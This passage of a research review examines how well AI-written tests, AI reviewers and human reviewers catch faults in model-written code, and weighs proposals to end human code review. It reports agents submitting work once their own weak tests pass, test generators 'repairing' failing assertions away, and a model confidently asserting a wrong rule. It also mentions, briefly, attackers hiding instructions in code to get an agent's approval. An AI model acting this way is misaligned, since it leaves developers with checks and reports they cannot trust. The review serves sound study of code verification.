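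Tests written from both the code and the description detected only 1.9 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap with tests written from the descriptions alone, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to check its tests and 4,374 from the descriptions alone, but the smaller set detected more faults.

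Companies can therefore improve model-written tests with little effort by keeping the code out of the conversation. Even then, the tests missed about three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had left out the easiest faults, which lowers the detection rate, but a model that misreads a request when writing the code may also misread it when writing the tests.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) used harder faults in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They kept a faulty program only if at most a quarter of the available tests could expose its fault, which left 6,066 programs. Model-written tests triggered 32% to 39% of these faults on average, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. Most of the tests that triggered a fault therefore had the same problem as the last assertion in the discount example.

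The test generator's settings may have lowered the detection rate further. The researchers used the default configuration, while Konstantinou and colleagues changed the same generator to repair only tests that didn't compile. A generator that also "repairs" failing assertions can remove the tests that detect faults.

Hamidi and colleagues then had a model rewrite the expected results from the task description, without seeing the code. Detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case rose from 1% to 28.6%. The improvement appeared only in test suites selected by mutation testing. The researchers say this is because the inputs in the other suites had not changed. That explanation is puzzling, because the expected results in those suites had changed, and detection depends on them too.

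Many companies use models to write regression tests, which record how a program behaves now so that later changes don't break it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put small faults into 145 past pull requests from three open-source projects. They kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed lines.

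Between 8% and 17% of these tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would fail if someone fixed the fault. In one case, the fault made a default call raise an error, and the new test required that error. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, and an ordinary generator would have discarded them because it keeps only tests that pass on the current code.

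When the researchers carried the faults forward through up to 49 later pull requests, 83% to 91% of such tests still protected their fault at the end. The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the rates may differ for a current model's mistakes.

In 99.8% of the cases the researchers could compare, the pull request had introduced the behaviour that the test protected. Comparing the code with the older version would therefore have shown a difference. But most pull requests change behaviour on purpose, so someone would still have had to recognise this change as unwanted.

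Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests doesn't guarantee that the tests will expect the right results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models invented requirements at similar rates with and without the code. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate was 13.8% when working from the code and 16.0% from a description. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real bugs without seeing the code. The results followed the requirements more closely than they followed the code, but their accuracy varied widely between bugs and models.

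### What one reliable message is worth

A fault that passes its author model's own tests can also damage later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers determined whether each request had succeeded. Agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a fault. Across ten models, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average.

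After each failed request, the researchers then told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. This raised the average to 59%. For the two models they tested in more detail, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which something that used to work broke.

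AI reviewers could not have supplied that message reliably. When the ten models judged finished programs, half of which were wrong, they were right 53% of the time. Some accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while others rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The test was hard because the models that wrote the wrong programs had checked them before submitting them, which probably removed most of the obvious faults. But an auditor of AI-written code has to find the faults that remain after such checks.

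### Who supplies the rule

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that AI review is circular when there is no specification, because the auditor can only compare the code with itself. The paper recommends writing requirements as scenarios that a computer can run. For the discount, one scenario would be "Given a basket of two mugs and one plate, when the customer checks out, then there is no discount." The author model's function would fail this scenario whatever any auditor thought of it.

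Zietsman's own experiments partly contradict the strong form of this argument. Without a specification, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. He then tried bugs that counted as errors only because they broke the rules of a specialised field. Four AI tools reviewed each function five times, and the table shows how many reviews found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
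|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The correct fuel reserves are 30 minutes for jet aircraft and 45 minutes for piston aircraft, but the fuel function had swapped them. In all five reviews, Claude stated that the swapped values were the official rule. Gemini gave the correct values, so a model from another developer can sometimes supply knowledge that the first one lacks. But no tool found the medical error, and no model can apply an unpublished company policy unless someone writes it down.

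Zietsman's scenarios caught every bug, but he wrote each one for a bug he already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how well scenarios work in ordinary use. Each experiment used only five functions, too few to show how often such gaps occur. The results are consistent with Anthropic's logic-bug test, in which code review found far more bugs once the model had the rule that the code violated.

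A specification can also be wrong. If the owner writes "three or more items" but means three of the same item, every scenario, test and proof based on that request will confirm the wrong behaviour. Zietsman leaves such errors to people, who can discover them by talking to users and watching them use the program. A practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that vague requirements now do more damage, because models turn them into code where an experienced engineer would object.

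### How well people judge model-written assertions

People could save time by checking a model's assertions instead of its code, since the assertions are often shorter. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, could judge such assertions. Each programmer judged ten cases, though the researchers later discarded a few rushed answers. In each case, the programmer saw a short function, a description of what it should do and a model-written assertion about its result. The programmer had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was correct too.

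The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. They reported confidence of about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and were no more confident when their judgements were right. More experienced programmers did no better.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but a wrong assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of programmers recognised that this assertion was wrong, while 92% recognised that the correct one for the same function was correct.

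At these rates, a programmer's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 90% of a model's assertions were correct, the programmers would approve 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the approved assertions would then be correct, only slightly more than the 90% before review.

In most cases, the programmers also saw a comment explaining the assertion. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve their judgement. They did worst with comments that left out part of what the assertion required. Their accuracy with these incomplete comments was 54%, which was significantly lower than with accurate comments but not significantly lower than the 63% with no comment. Incomplete comments still raised their confidence, from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25, without making them more accurate.

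Older OpenAI models wrote the assertions, and the functions were short. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but people might not find the remaining ones easier to recognise.

An AI's report can also improve a person's review, as CriticGPT's criticisms did for the contractors in OpenAI's experiment. A criticism may help more than an explanation because it names a suspected fault that the reader can look for in the code.

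### When a clean report replaces reading

Neither experiment measured what people do after an auditor reports no problems. OpenAI warns that teams could treat such a report as a guarantee. This is plausible, but the effect of doing so depends on how good the auditor is.

Suppose a human reviewer would find 30 of 100 faults and an auditor finds 80. If their misses are unrelated, 14 faults remain after both have checked the code. If the reviewer trusts every clean report and stops reading, 20 remain, still far fewer than the 70 that would remain without an auditor. But if the auditor finds only 26, matching Copilot's 26% recall in the public ranking, and the reviewer stops reading, 74 remain, which is worse for the company than having no auditor.

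### Whether people should still inspect every change

In the position paper *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop asking people to inspect most of the code that models write. He reports no new experiment, but cites research showing that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review, and a Microsoft study which concluded that reviews rarely catch deep logical faults. In his view, people who review AI-written code mostly approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, so requiring their approval slows the work without making it safer.

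His evidence that human review is costly and unreliable is fairly strong, and Kaufman and Murali's results support it. His evidence that agents can take over is weaker. He relies heavily on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. The share that agents solved rose from under 2% to more than 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench measures how well agents write fixes, and the projects' own tests decide whether a fix works, so it doesn't show that an agent can recognise a bad fix without those tests. The models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment completed most individual requests but were barely better than chance as reviewers.

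Monperrus accepts that agents can miss faults and recommends that several agents, possibly based on different models, agree before a change goes ahead. How much this helps depends on how differently the agents fail, but he and other researchers found that coding agents' programs tend to fail together.

He also acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write. His answer is to use the most capable specialised security models as reviewers. This could reduce the number of missed flaws, but he gives no measurements of whether such a reviewer misses the same ones as the model that wrote the code. He concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of attackers hiding instructions in the code to make the agent approve it.

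Others put more weight on what people know about the program's purpose. Zietsman would use scenarios and other automatic checks to determine whether the code behaves correctly, use AI review mainly for the structure of the code base, and leave the requirements to people. Practitioners in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* agree with Monperrus that review has become the bottleneck. One said checking an AI-written implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. But the practitioners also said the quality of the specification now matters more.

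The evidence about people's role comes from interviews and small experiments with planted bugs. It shows that someone has to supply requirements the model doesn't know, but it doesn't show that people who read every change will catch the faults caused by missing requirements.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Monperrus's paper suggests. He would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The dispute is mainly about routine changes. Neither side cites a trial that compared how many faults got through in teams that stopped human review and teams that kept it.

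Routine changes can also be hard to identify. The discount function is four lines long and passes its tests, so an automatic classifier could easily rate it as low-risk. But its fault is a misread requirement, a kind of error both sides would leave to a person to catch.

That person doesn't have to read the code. The company could show the owner a few baskets with their discounts, including two mugs and a plate at 10% off, and ask whether each is right. The owner knows the policy and could quickly reject the wrong one. Cuadron and Gupta similarly advise users to try each feature before asking for the next one. They also found that mistaken objections do little harm. When they wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of chains the agents completed fell by at most 2 percentage points.
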